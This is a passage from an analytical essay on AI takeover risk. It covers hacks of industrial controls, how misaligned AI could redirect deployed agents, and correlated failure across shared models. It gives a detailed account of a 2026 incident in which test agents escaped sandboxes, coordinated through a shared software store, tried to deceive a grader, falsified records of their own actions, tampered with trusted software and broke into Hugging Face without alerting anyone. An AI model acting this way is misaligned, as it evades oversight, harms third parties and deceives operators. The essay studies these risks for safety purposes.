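Scarce expertise is another explanation. Hannenberg (2025), in *Global ICS Exposures*, says that direct attacks on industrial controls are less common because they demand technical skill. How much skill depends on the attack. A French security engineer said of the refrigeration attack that "a 15-year-old kid could have done this", whereas Stuxnet's makers had to understand how a centrifuge fails and what its operators expected to see. Damaging a machine in a way that staff can't quickly repair takes far more skill than stopping one whose password is public.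 Some attackers are now trying to learn. Security Affairs' *CISA Urges Utilities to Remove Internet-Exposed PLCs After Minnesota Attacks* reports that they have begun to steal the files that describe how a plant's controllers work.

The need for specialist knowledge of each plant would probably be the first barrier to fail, because an AI system can learn from technical manuals and copies of it can study many plants at once. In an early example from January 2026, human attackers broke into the office network of a water utility in Mexico and used Anthropic's Claude to explore it. Claude found a device that was connected to the water controls and had a login page protected by a single password, and judged it a possible way in. Dragos, an industrial security company, described the case, and its chief executive's account appears in HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも 元米軍のセキュリティ専門家が警鐘*. This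 was misuse rather than misalignment, but a misaligned AI could use the same skill.

The same executive's third explanation is the variety of the equipment. Until about 2021, he says, infrastructure differed so much between countries and industries that attackers had to build each destructive attack from scratch. A substation in Washington and one in Tokyo used different machines and protocols. Variety still hampered the attackers in Poland. They failed to get into operator workstations that had a different password from the rest, and to reach some motor controllers whose settings they had apparently not checked.

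Standardisation is weakening the protection that variety provides. More than 500 hardware makers use the same controller software, CODESYS, and installers tend to repeat one configuration, including its mistakes, at every site they set up. Central management reduces variety further, because one account may then control equipment of several makes. Where variety remains, an attacker has to do more work, but a capable AI would have plenty of labour available. Variety would slow such an AI down, but it can't be relied on to stop it.

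Physical protection is harder to defeat by hacking. A mechanical relief valve opens when the pressure is too high, whatever the control software commands. Spare capacity also helps. CERT Polska reports that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 wind and solar farms had stopped generating. To cause a blackout, an attacker would need to take many more farms, or larger plants, offline.

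But many modern safety devices run on software. The Triton malware targeted digital safety controllers, and at two Polish sites attackers disabled the digital relays that detect and isolate electrical faults. A plant that replaces a mechanical cut-out with a networked one may get better diagnostics, but it loses a barrier that intruders could not reprogram.

### How far manual fallback would hold

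The fifth brake, manual fallback, is the ability to run a system by hand when its software fails or cannot be trusted. It did the most to limit the damage in Ukraine. When hackers took over a pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in 2023, its operators disconnected the controller and ran the station by hand. In the American water attacks of 2026, the FBI found that the harm depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation. Alpena Township in Michigan lost remote monitoring of its water and sewer systems, but both services kept running, according to DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack* (2026).

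Manual control works against any attacker, however intelligent, provided that enough trained people can reach the equipment and see its true condition. But utilities connected their plants partly so that they could employ fewer people, so there may be too few to take over. Staff may also not know that they need to take over, as Stuxnet's false readings showed. And manual control can't undo some damage, such as food that spoiled while a refrigerator was off.

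Scale is probably the greatest weakness of manual operation as a fallback. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a water company has 60 unstaffed pumping stations and 10 crews, and that each station needs a crew on site while it runs by hand. If an attack disables 8 stations, the company can run all 8 by hand. If it disables all 60, the company can run only 10, and the other 50 stay down until somebody repairs the controls. The crews are equally skilled in both cases, and an emergency drill that rehearsed only the smaller failure may have gone perfectly.

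Local crews could handle most past attacks. An AI that could attack many utilities at once might overwhelm them, particularly if it could disable controls again after they were repaired. Leo Simonovich, an executive at Siemens Energy, argued in POWER that AI can now find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from an intrusion. His company sells industrial security, so he has a commercial interest in raising the alarm. The Polish heating plant recovered much faster than that, but its staff had backups ready and only one plant to restore.

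### Devices that obey and agents that plan

The history of connected devices is a good guide to what a misaligned AI could reach, but a worse guide to what it would do there. An infected camera only carries out its operator's commands. It can't choose a better target or work out why other devices are dropping off the network. Rebooting a camera infected with the Mirai malware was enough to remove it from memory.

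The automated part of the Polish attack had similar limits. It worked through the devices on each network in order of address, and CERT Polska observed that when it failed on one device, it did not try the rest. An AI agent could have investigated the failure, tried another route or moved on to the next device. People can do this too, but a human team can only give full attention to a few sites at a time. Many of the failures that limited past attacks were this ordinary, such as a wrong assumption about a setting or a password that didn't work, and an agent that can plan would overcome more of them.

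The comparison can also overstate the risk from outsiders. A controller with a factory password accepts commands from anyone who logs in, whereas an AI agent may recognise a harmful instruction and refuse it or alert its owner. An outsider might therefore find a fleet of agents harder to redirect than a fleet of cameras. That protection disappears if the agents are themselves misaligned, because they could then cause harm without being redirected.

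## Deployed AI agents as labour that could be redirected

A takeover would require a lot of ordinary work, such as writing software, breaking into networks, moving money, keeping the power on and dealing with whatever goes wrong. People who try to seize power need soldiers, clerks and engineers, any of whom can refuse or go to the police. A misaligned AI that couldn't win over enough people would need machines to do the work.

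As an invented example, suppose a misaligned AI's plan requires a million hours of skilled computer work within one month. At 160 hours per person, the AI would have to recruit 6,250 people and keep them all quiet. An agent that worked as well as a person and never stopped would work 720 hours in that month, so about 1,400 agents would be enough.

A misaligned AI could start new copies of itself, which would presumably share its aims but would need computers to run on. It could also redirect agents that already work for other people, who have paid for the computers and given the agents their access.

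### How many copies could run

The writer Holden Karnofsky estimated the possible number of copies in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so whoever trained it could use the same amount of computing to run a great many copies:

copies that can run for a year = computing used in training ÷ computing one copy uses in a year

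Suppose training takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so each copy uses about 3.15 × 10²¹ operations a year. The compute used for training could therefore run about 320 million copies for a year. If each copy needed ten times as much reasoning to do its job, the same compute could run only about 32 million.

Karnofsky based his cost estimates on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which offers a way to estimate the cost of training and running human-level AI. He imagined a system, built around 2036, that could do more or less anything a person can do while working remotely. Its developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then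 earn money and rent more hardware.

People could switch off the servers the AIs run on. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he thinks that, with so many of them, they would probably find somewhere safe to run. For example, human allies might rent servers for them. He also argues that a world with little AI in use might be more dangerous in some ways, because one AI could copy itself with few rivals for server space. But such a world would probably have fewer data centres for it to use.

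The estimate covers only how much labour could exist. Karnofsky assumed that the AIs would work together against people.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI started at least tens of thousands of agents for a set of security tests in July 2026, and that many ran for several days. That is thousands of times fewer than Karnofsky's figure, and today's agents can't do everything a remote worker can. But OpenAI chose the number to suit its tests, so one company can run at least that many agents at once and may be able to run more.

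### What deployed agents can touch

The danger from redirected agents depends on what their owners have connected them to. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol, currently the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected them from public software repositories and sorted them into three kinds:

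- perception tools, which read data, such as a web search;
- reasoning tools, which analyse data or ideas;
- action tools, which change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone.

Stein estimated use by counting downloads of 42,498 of the tools. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads in 16 months. Most of the rise came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. An agent with one of these can do much of what its owner's logins allow, so a list of special-purpose tools understates what it can do.

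About 67% of the tools, and 90% of downloads, are for software development and other IT work. A misaligned AI that redirected today's agents would therefore get mostly coding agents, which would be useful to it because they can alter software that other people rely on.

Stein also rated how much is at stake when an agent uses a tool. The rating comes from O*NET, an American database of occupations that scores how much the decisions in each job affect other people or the employer. Most action tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files. High-stakes tools can trade on financial markets, transfer cryptocurrency or change who has access to a company's shared documents. Stein tracked financial transactions, a fast-growing use, in a trial with the UK's financial authorities.

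An occupational score is only a rough guide to what would help in a takeover. Editing a file counts as medium-stakes work whether the file is a holiday rota or the settings of a power station. The study also counts downloads, so it can't show whether anyone used a tool afterwards. It leaves out private tools that companies build for their own systems. These may well be more powerful, since a bank has little reason to publish the tool that connects its agents to its payment system.

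### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence on whether agents would cooperate in work their operator hadn't approved comes from an attack in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack. Wijk and Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records of about 1,300 agents.

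The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether an AI model can break into software using a specified weakness. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from the internet and from the other agents. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

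Agents began leaving each other notes in a shared software store in May, when one that was missing a file during training asked for it there. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and OpenAI's staff traced the activity to agents exchanging messages through the store. The staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the store, and staff then found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI replaced the store, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders in charge of incident response still didn't realise that the agents were communicating or understand why it mattered.

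On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in the new store. Others soon found it. After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this improvised message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents quickly worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check their records and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive this grader. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

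Some of the agents thought Hugging Face might hold clues about the grading. On 10 July an agent found valid Hugging Face logins that people had left exposed online, and shared them. Early the next morning it found a way to extract private data from the company's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon they began running their own commands on the servers. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling one machine to having administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents took part, and they downloaded data that included four private code repositories.

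At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later without knowing whose agents were responsible. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

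OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July, this time about agents interfering with OpenAI's own systems. The next day staff found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and realised the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. Nine days had passed since agents first got into Hugging Face's servers.

### What the agents' cooperation shows

Although nobody told these agents to work together, they divided up the work, appointed owners for shared projects and developed rules for pausing or vetoing risky steps. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of agents trying to leave the work to others, a common problem when people share a project.

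Most agents in the test never used the message board. But of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, so reluctance did little to limit participation among agents that knew about the board. None of the agents studied tried to alert a human, and only three to six considered it.

The agents often cooperated poorly. One asked if anyone objected to a risky step, waited about 40 seconds and went ahead. Another, at a fellow agent's urging, tried to force its container to reset and never came back. In the period the investigators studied, the agents also never found a general way to fool the grader.

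These agents were being tested at one company, not deployed by many. They had similar tasks, had often run into the same obstacle and could all reach the same software store. About 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and which it never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, but without all its usual safeguards.

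OpenAI says those safeguards make a large difference. In its preliminary experiments, models running with the instructions and software it uses for its products could be more than 100 times less likely to break into outside systems during ExploitGym. OpenAI is estimating the safety of its own products, but the result suggests that a stripped-down test is a poor measure of how a deployed agent would behave.

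The independent account has weaknesses too. There was too much material for people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. They found that it made errors and was too charitable to the agents. OpenAI also chose which dates the investigators could examine and removed some details before publication.

### How a misaligned AI could redirect other firms' agents

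Copies of one model might already share an aim, in which case no one would have to redirect them. If a bank, a shipping company and a hospital all used the same model, they might not notice the shared aim until the copies acted together. The Hugging Face agents understood each other's cryptic messages at once, perhaps because most were copies of the same model, but their tasks also gave them a reason to cooperate. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, while 21 wanted to help the other agents. Copies at a bank and a hospital would have different jobs, so any common aim would have to come from their training.

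Copies of one model can also behave differently. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and chose not to take part. The risk of copies failing together still matters, because they share any faults left by their training.

Instructions could also spread from one agent to another. On 9 July an agent posted a method for falsifying parts of the record of its own actions. By the end of that day at least 30 agents had done this, and by 13 July at least 96 had, about 7% of the agents in the investigators' data. They did so only in small trials. Posts also outlasted the agents that wrote them. On 19 July, agents running on another OpenAI model found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the store.

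This is still far from mass redirection, because the agents could all read and write in one place and went looking for help there. Agents at separate companies have no such place, so an instruction would have to reach them through the emails, documents and web pages they read. Stein notes that criminals have already manipulated agents into leaking information or sending them cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. To spread, an instruction would also have to make each agent obey it and pass it on.

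A compromised update or extension could reach many agents at once, because companies often install software from a supplier they trust without checking it again. From 9 July, OpenAI's agents tried something similar. They got the shared store to save their altered software under the name of a trusted program, so that OpenAI's machines would run it the next time they fetched that program. OpenAI confirmed that the swap worked but found no evidence that any machine had run the altered version. On 13 July, agents also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but the proposal was closed before the change became part of any product.

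Both attempts failed when someone else's machine had to accept the altered software. An attack through a popular extension would have a better chance, because users request its updates themselves. AI is also helping to make a growing share of extensions. Stein found signs of AI help in 6% of new packages of agent tools in January 2025 and in 62% by February 2026. If the coding agents behind those packages were misaligned, they could tamper with an update without having to break in anywhere.

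A misaligned AI could also persuade other agents to work for it. One of the Hugging Face agents acted as an organiser and sent roughly 10% of the assignments on the message board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. It also appointed recruiters, which looked for agents that were running out of computing time and urged them to try experiments that might ruin their own tasks.

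One of those agents tried to delay an experiment it had promised to run. A recruiter replied that the agent had nothing to lose, since it had already seen its flag and would fail anyway, and that the results would "save hundreds". The agent decided to run the experiment, though the investigators couldn't confirm that it did.

Such appeals worked on agents that believed their tasks were hopeless. A deployed agent with a job it can finish has more to lose and can usually ask its user what to do. Persuasion also restrained an agent that proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data. It dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get past security.

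### Whether the agents had gone "rogue"

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites a BBC headline reporting that OpenAI said its AI "went rogue". Others thought this wording made a badly run test sound like a rebellion. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the AI didn't know it was hacking and "was just completing a task". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Willison (2026), in *The first known runaway AI agent*, links to a commentary in which Martin Alderson asks whether the affair might have been "a very bad marketing stunt".

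There is a lot of evidence that security was poor. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI had given many agents the same login for the shared store, and it restarted the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken the store over. Willison (2026) quotes a cloud company's technology chief as saying that the agents also worked through a service that one of the company's customers had left open to anyone on the internet. OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" caused by impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents.

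Those who see a loss of control reply that weak security explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked another company. The agents weren't simply doing their assigned task, because their instructions allowed them to exploit only one specified weakness in one target. Fortune's description also came a month before Wijk and colleagues published agents' private reasoning, in which many acknowledged that their actions were out of bounds. One of these agents then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators checked only 10 to 30 records on this point, so it is uncertain how often agents reasoned this way.

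Cotra, writing for Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes it as the first known case in which a company lost control of its AIs so badly that they did something that would be a serious felony for a person. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seem ready to acknowledge what it implies. (The column's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.)

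The agents were trying to pass a test, and they stopped pursuing parts of Hugging Face that didn't help with that, so "rogue" is misleading if it suggests that they had turned against people. But they were misaligned in the sense used here, because OpenAI neither intended nor would have accepted what they were trying to do. OpenAI also found a likely cause in its training. Models had sometimes earned rewards for cheating or for probing systems outside their task, and they did both more often as training went on. Like the agent that learned to go to the coin's old location, they had learned something their training wasn't meant to teach.

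Several hundred of the agents worked for days on a project that their operator would have stopped, and most of them did so because other agents had shown them how. For the question of labour, this matters more than whether the agents were hostile.

### What limits redirected labour

Owners can revoke an agent's accounts. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen logins on 13 July, some agents treated the failure as an overloaded service and waited, while another posted on the message board that the login no longer worked. Early on 20 July, OpenAI closed 311 of the software stores that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every job that used the family of research models involved, but OpenAI later found another, little-used version and shut it down on 29 July. A provider could also shut down its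 customers' agents.

Revoking accounts works only if the owner knows which ones to revoke. The agents that regained access on 19 July didn't need a surviving account because they could make a new one. In a mass redirection, thousands of companies would have to find and cancel the right accounts at about the same time. Many would first have to learn that their agents were involved, and OpenAI took nine days to learn this about its own agents on its own computers.

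Computing is expensive, and someone is billed for it. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days just to analyse the agents' records. Heavy use also attracts attention, as it did when the agents crashed OpenAI's software store on 4 July.

An owner can also give each agent a fixed budget. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, and each has a budget for eight hours of work a day but needs only seven to do its job. A misaligned AI could redirect at most 1,000 hours a day without leaving the company's own work undone. The plan that needed a million hours in a month would take about 33 such companies, and it would have to go unnoticed at all of them. The AI could take all eight hours from each agent if it stopped hiding, but the owners would soon find out.

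Narrow permissions limit what each redirected agent can do. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society which areas of AI security mattered most. A framework for controlling agents' permissions in detail came third, behind both a strategy to deter foreign states' attacks on AI and better sharing of information about incidents. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from these recommendations.

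Narrow permissions stopped some of the agents at Hugging Face. One obtained a temporary login for a single server and could read information about that server, but the system refused its attempts to see more. But in OpenAI's software store, the agents needed only the permissions for installing software to set up their message board. An owner who checks what one agent can do with a permission may therefore miss what many agents can do with it together.

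## Shared models and the chance that many systems fail together

Suppose a hospital, a port and a bank buy AI agents from three different companies that all use the same underlying model. A forgery that fooled one agent would probably fool the others, as with the ten copied operators in the blackout example, even though the customers may think they have three separate systems. The difficulty of seizing a society therefore depends less on how many AI systems it deploys than on how many of them could fail for the same reason.

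Failing can mean that a system stops working, falls for a trick or acts on an unwanted aim. Many systems could fail together because of:

- identical weights, since copies of one model share whatever blind spots and aims its training produced;
- similar training, since different companies' models may learn from much the same text by much the same methods;
- a common service, such as a cloud provider or a supplier of updates, which can stop or expose models that otherwise have nothing in common.

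A firm that switches to another developer's model no longer depends on the old model's weights. But the new model may still share many of the old one's flaws if the two were trained in similar ways, and the firm still depends on any cloud provider that both developers use.

### How one shared cause changes the odds

Engineers call it common-cause failure when several systems fail for the same reason. Nuclear plants have spare pumps and valves so that one breakdown does no harm, but past safety assessments found that common causes were the main reason the spares were unavailable too.

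Suppose ten systems each fail with probability 1%. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail together is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which in practice means never. To allow for shared causes, engineers most often use Fleming's beta factor, which according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) is still the default in safety standards such as IEC 61508. Beta (β) is the fraction of each system's failures that come from a cause affecting the whole group. If each of n systems fails with probability p, then:

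chance that all fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that the shared cause occurs, and the second is the chance that every system fails for its own reasons. If β is 0.1, the sum is 0.001 + 0.009¹⁰, or about 0.1%. That is 10¹⁷ times the chance for independent systems, although each system is as reliable as before.

| Share of failures with a common cause | 2 systems all fail | 10 systems all fail | 100 systems all fail |
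|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ |
| 1% | about 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

With a beta of 10%, going from 10 systems to 100 does not noticeably change the chance that they all fail together. Cutting beta to 1% makes a joint failure ten times less likely.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the same method to three AI agents that answer the same question and decide by majority vote. If all of the strongest agent's failures have a shared cause, the three together cannot be more reliable than that agent alone. The program that counts the votes can also fail, and adding agents does not reduce that risk.

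The figure of one tenth used above is only an illustration. Engineers can estimate beta for pumps from records of past breakdowns, but nobody has comparable records of AI systems acting on unwanted aims. The formula also assumes that a shared cause makes every system in the group fail, but a real one might make six out of ten fail.

A more serious problem is that the formula models failures as accidental. Unlike corrosion in a set of pumps, a misaligned AI would look for a weakness that many systems share. If it found one, its chance of defeating those systems together could be much higher than the rate at which that weakness causes accidents.

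### Copies of one model

Copies of a model add less than their number suggests. In the forecasting experiments of *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on one model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The calculation uses ρ, the correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together:

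effective number of agents = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The measured correlation (ρ) was about 0.68, so ten agents are equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent agents. More copies would hardly help, because this number can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is about 1.5. A market of ten agents got 67.6% of questions right and a single agent got 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

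Some of this overlap occurs because some questions are hard for every model. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) separates this shared difficulty from model-specific overlap in tasks where copies of a model must infer what their teammates are thinking, including the card game Hanabi. Shared difficulty alone made joint errors 3.8 to 11.2 times as common as they would be if the copies erred independently. The more accurate models also had model-specific overlap, which multiplied joint errors by 1.66 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mixing different models removes only the model-specific overlap.

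### Different models with the same faults

When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often pick the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on two public leaderboards. The first had 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. The second had 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and the rate was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

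Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared errors more often, but accurate models tended to share errors even when they came from different companies. When one Google model and one from a company called Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, so using both would have given a buyer almost no variety. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

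Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably weak, so not all of the agreement was error. Even so, the firms' decisions were far from independent, and the same might be true of 20 AI systems meant to stop a misaligned AI.

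*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Accurate models agree a lot simply because they are often right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. The trend is a concern for AI reviewers as well as for the systems they review. The tests were all multiple-choice, and the paper did not establish why the trend exists. But if it continues, the models that companies most want to deploy will also be the most likely to fail together.

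In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026), Tieman and Markou looked for pairs of models that fail more independently. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then used file compression to compare the models, since two texts with similar patterns compress well together. On ten separate sets of test questions, the pairs of models whose writing had the least in common shared fewer mistakes.

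Tieman and Markou's score for shared mistakes adjusts for wrong answers that all models tend to give, so 0 means that two models' mistakes overlap no more than chance would predict. The score averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and about half that, 0.086, for the most different, so even the most different pairs had some excess overlap on average. Tieman and Markou have not tested whether choosing the most different pairs makes a combined system more reliable.

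Mixing also helped only in part in other studies. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), AI agents wrote the same program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 146 pairs in different languages that could be compared, 81 failed on exactly the same cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that taking the majority answer of three AI-written programs cut average failures from about 387 to 131. But a majority vote can beat a typical member of the group and still do worse than the best one. When 15 models voted on questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%.

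These tests all concern mistakes, and two models can make the same mistake about Colombian law while having different goals. The results are therefore better evidence that one deception could fool many systems than that many systems would join a takeover.

### Whether alignment methods would fail together

Models are more likely to develop unwanted aims when alignment methods fail. Because no single method is reliable, developers plan to combine several. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that this works only if the methods fail in different circumstances. If ten methods each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they always fail together.

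Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the methods are cheap and easy to add to current training:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the kind they prefer;
- a version of this in which another AI does the rating;
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.

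They judged that five conditions could make all three methods fail. The model might become too capable for its supervisors, or improve too suddenly. It might learn early on to fake good behaviour. It might turn broadly harmful after training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. Judging an answer might be no easier than producing one. Or the model might draw the wrong lesson from its training, like the agent that went to the coin's old location. The two methods that can use AI supervisors could also fail if the AIs colluded.

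More expensive or less developed methods have different weaknesses. In AI debate, two systems argue in front of a human judge, which could expose a deceptive model unless the debaters collude. Representation engineering alters a model's internal activity directly, so collusion doesn't matter, but a model that had already learned to deceive might get around it. Dung and Mai think combining the two would cover almost every condition on their list, if developers can make them work together. Six of the seven methods could still fail if a model learns the wrong lesson from training.

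These are judgements rather than experimental results, and the authors call them exploratory. The paper is also inconsistent about iterated amplification, which is not prone to deception or collusion according to its table but possibly prone to both according to its text.

Dung and Mai considered several methods protecting one system, but their reasoning extends to a whole industry. If rival developers rely on the same cheap methods, one flaw could leave several companies' models misaligned at about the same time. Those models might still have different goals and no reason to help each other, but if they all stopped serving people at once, that might be enough to cause the kind of breakdown Christiano described.

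### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-measured case of failure through a common service is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which did not involve misalignment. CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors computers for signs of intruders. At 04:09 UTC that day, it sent a routine update to its customers' Windows machines, and the machines that received it crashed. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) gives Microsoft's estimate that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines stopped flights, hospitals cancelled appointments and television stations went off the air, according to TechTarget and The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*.

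CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an update that made the software read a 21st item of data when there were only 20. Tests had missed the mismatch because every test version accepted any value in the 21st position, and the program that checked updates before release was written on the wrong assumption that the item would be there. The software runs in the most privileged part of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer.

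Customers could run an older version of the software, but they had less control over updates of this kind, which CrowdStrike did not release in stages. As a result, systems at airlines and hospitals with no other connection failed on the same morning. In its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike promised to send future updates to a small group of machines first. If it had done this in July, the fault would probably have stopped only a few offices.

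CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected every machine that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had already crashed. Staff had to apply the workaround to each computer by hand unless they could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. By 29 July about 99% of the machines were back online.

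The outage shows how far one trusted update can reach, in this case through software meant to protect people. But the update only stopped the machines, whereas a misaligned AI using them in a takeover would have to keep them running and make them do something useful to it, preferably without anyone noticing.

### Few suppliers or many

Security specialists had worried about this kind of dependence for decades. In 2003, Dan Geer and six colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance was a security risk because one flaw in its software could expose most of the world's computers. They compared it to a monoculture, a field planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. CrowdStrike's 2024 update did not affect Mac and Linux computers, as this argument would predict.

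In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn against relying on the analogy with crop monocultures. They examined algorithms that make decisions in fields such as hiring and lending, and found that some considerations favour using many algorithms and others favour using one. They were mainly concerned with fairness, so their doubts apply only indirectly to sabotage.

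A stronger reason for having few suppliers is that a fault then has to be fixed in fewer places. If 1,000 firms use AI from one supplier, a flaw in its model affects all of them, but one company can fix it. If 20 suppliers serve 50 firms each, a flaw in one model affects only 50 firms. But if the flaw comes from a training method that every supplier uses, all 20 have to fix it, and some firms stay exposed until the slowest supplier has finished. Exposed pumps and cameras are an extreme case, since researchers often cannot identify their owners.

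A supplier can correct a fault centrally only if it notices the fault and keeps control of its own systems. CrowdStrike noticed within minutes or hours because computers were crashing, but a misaligned model might give no sign of trouble. A misaligned AI that took over a supplier's updates could reach every system the supplier can.

In 2026 the market is concentrated in some ways and varied in others. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, treats dependence on a handful of model providers as a single point of failure, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds the small number of cloud providers. Many agents also connect to other software through the same protocol, the one used by all the tools that Stein counted. But each provider offers several families of models that may fail in different ways, and buyers can choose from dozens of models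 by different developers. Tieman and Markou tested 38 models, though they reached 29 of them through a single service, OpenRouter.

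## Human approval steps and what happens when they are automated

Sharing one AI model is riskiest where it replaces people who each made their own judgment. When a bank replaces 40 payment clerks with copies of one model, it loses 40 people who might each have found an order strange. The bank may not notice the loss, because it hired them to process payments and never thought of them as a defence.

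Some human approval steps are designed barriers. An organisation puts a person there to prevent a particular harm, such as the second manager who has to sign a large cheque. Others are incidental barriers, where the organisation needed a person only to do the work, but that person could also notice a problem, refuse or delay. A lorry driver's job is to drive, but a driver can also refuse to take weapons to people who are staging a coup.

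A company that automates a designed barrier usually knows what the barrier was for and can install another check. Hardly anyone keeps a list of incidental barriers, so they tend to disappear when the human's job is automated.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

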